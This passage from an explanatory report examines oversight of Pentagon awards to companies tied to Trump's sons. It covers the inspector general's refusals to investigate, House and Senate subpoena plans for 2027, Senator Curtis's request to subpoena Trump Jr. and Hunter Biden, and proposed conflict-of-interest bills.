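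Moring's record suggests he may decline. Warren's office counted four earlier requests that he turned down in March and April 2026, on subjects including conflicts of interest in immigration contracts and the Qatari jet that the Pentagon accepted for the president's use. In April he also refused to examine an Army helicopter flight near the musician Kid Rock's home. The Miami Herald reported that he refused because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had "decided not to pursue this matter". If Moring reasoned the same way about the awards, Hegseth could in effect decide whether anyone reviewed his own department's contracts. By law, a defense secretary can block an inspector general's investigation only on certain national security grounds, and Congress must then be notified.

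Trump fired the previous Senate-confirmed inspector general, Robert Storch, in his first week back in office. Moring, a former Pentagon lawyer, took the oath in December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Platte Moring Sworn In as New DOW Inspector General*. Democrats have criticized Moring, and so has Charles Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In a dispute over an old cloud computing contract, Grassley (2026) accused Moring's office of taking positions "antithetical to the purpose and spirit of Inspectors General."

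### Who can issue subpoenas from January 2027

The recipient of a letter from a member of Congress can ignore it, but a committee subpoena is a legal order. The majority party controls whether a committee issues one, so Republicans were able to defeat the March motion to subpoena Trump Jr., a Pentagon official and a Vulcan executive. Democrats will have the majority when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027.

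Garcia is expected to chair the House Oversight Committee. CBS News' *Top Oversight Democrat sends letters to 12 people close to Trump* (2026) reported that he had begun preparing investigations into the administration and the family's businesses. Garcia told Trump Jr. to preserve all records about his ventures and any benefit from federal contracts or inside information, in a letter that Oversight Democrats (2026) published on November 18. The letter can't compel Trump Jr. to hand anything over, but he could face an obstruction charge if he destroys records after receiving it.

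Garcia also wrote that this oversight was "essential for legislative reform", which matters legally because the Supreme Court allows Congress to investigate only for a legislative purpose. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Court told judges to be especially careful with subpoenas for a president's personal papers. The Trump family could argue that judges should be equally careful with subpoenas for its business records.

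Raskin, who is in line to chair the House Judiciary Committee, has started by writing to companies in 1789's portfolio. On November 23 he asked Hadrian and three others to provide, by December 7, their communications with 1789 since November 2024, their investment agreements and their valuations. Those documents would show how much 1789 paid and what it owns.

House subpoenas may yield the most from companies, which have fewer legal grounds to resist than the White House. The White House can claim executive privilege over Navarro's messages. Subpoenas are also hard to enforce against people close to the president. The Biden Justice Department prosecuted Navarro for defying a subpoena, but Trump's department is unlikely to do the same to Trump's aides or sons. The House would probably have to sue, and the case could continue after that Congress ends.

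### The call to subpoena Trump Jr. and Hunter Biden

On September 21, 2026, Republican Senator John Curtis of Utah asked Grassley to subpoena both Trump Jr. and Hunter Biden, President Biden's son. Everett's *Republican senator* (2026) reported that he wanted the committee to examine "the use of presidential family relationships for private financial benefit". Curtis made the request after ProPublica reported that a Russian oligarch had paid for a party at Trump Jr.'s wedding; the Pentagon awards did not prompt it. ABC News' *Republican senator calls for Judiciary Committee to subpoena Donald Trump Jr* (2026) described his focus as the two sons' associations with foreign leaders.

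The comparison to Hunter Biden is legally sound. He took a paid seat on the board of a Ukrainian gas company while his father was vice president, and Section 208 did not bind him either. House Republicans spent more than a year investigating the Bidens without proving that Joe Biden had traded an official act for money. The main difference is that Hunter Biden's best-known payments came from foreign companies, while the Trump sons' companies seek money from agencies their father controls.

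Joe Biden pardoned his son Hunter in December 2024 for any federal crimes since 2014, but Trump Jr. has no such pardon. Hunter's pardon would make it harder for him to refuse to testify by citing the risk of incriminating himself.

Curtis said his request was "not anti-Donald Trump Jr.", according to KSL's *Senate Republicans split on Curtis' request to subpoena Trump Jr., Hunter Biden* (2026). Grassley promised to take it seriously but gave no date for a hearing. Committee Republicans complained that Democrats had "actively sought to undermine" Grassley's inquiry into Hunter Biden. John Cornyn and Thom Tillis supported Curtis, but both leave the Senate in January. Dick Durbin, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed with the request and called it "a gutsy move". He is also retiring, so other Democrats will decide whether to take up the request.

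### Proposals to change the law

Of the main proposals before Congress, only Senator Warren's would directly restrict federal money for companies that a president's adult children partly own.

| Proposal | Main effect | Status | Effect on the sons' companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren's defense-bill amendment | Bars the Office of Strategic Capital from investing in companies in which top officials or their immediate families have a significant stake | Republicans blocked it | Could bar some deals |
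| Section 903 of the Senate defense bill | Sets a code of conduct for staff at the Pentagon's investment offices | In the Senate committee's bill | No ban |
| Sell Your Stocks or Step Down Act | Bans the president and other officials, their spouses and dependent children from owning or trading stocks | In committee since August 2026 | None |
| Bill on contractors' political donations | Bars the leaders of federal contractors from making campaign donations | Proposed by November 2026 | None on awards |
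| ELON MUSK Act | Ends contracts held by special government employees, who work for the government temporarily | Announced in February 2025 | None |

Warren told NOTUS that "there was not even a debate" on her amendment (*Republicans Block Pentagon Investment Ban Aimed at Trump Family*).

The amendment might not have stopped the Vulcan deal. Her office's August letter describes it as a ban on equity investments, or purchases of ownership, and most of Vulcan's package was a loan. The Pentagon's warrants might have brought the deal under the ban, but only if Trump Jr.'s interest through 1789 counted as significant. Her office asked the inspector general whether the proposals would have blocked any of the Pentagon's equity deals since 2025.

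A stricter ban that disqualified any company in which the family had an interest could stop the Space Force from using SpaceX, its busiest launch provider, because 1789 holds a minute stake in it. A threshold of 5 percent would avoid that, but it would exempt most of the holdings that critics object to. A ban based on a company's purpose would be no easier to write. Ethics experts told the Post that the brothers should stay out of companies whose primary business is seeking government contracts, but many of the brothers' companies also sell to other customers.

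The stock bill would affect the president's own Dell and Nvidia shares. Officials would have 30 days to sell, and those who refused would face daily fines that could reach half the value of their portfolios. QuorumCivic's *Congress moves to ban stock trading by federal officials and their families* (2026) warned that the deadline could force owners to sell at poor prices, and that spouses who work as traders could still trade for clients.

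The donations bill concerns Trump's allies rather than his relatives. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Musk is the target of a new Democratic bill* that companies with federal contracts already can't make campaign contributions, and that Democrats want to extend the ban to the people who run them. It would presumably cover Hadrian's Chris Power, a Republican donor. Opponents could argue that it restricts the political speech of people who hold no contract themselves.

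The House had passed its own version of the annual defense bill by July 2026, and a vote on a compromise was not expected until after the midterm elections, according to the trade association ASA's summary, *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. It is unclear whether the final text will include the code of conduct. Democrats could propose Warren's ban again in the next defense bill. Congress nearly always passes the annual bill, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.
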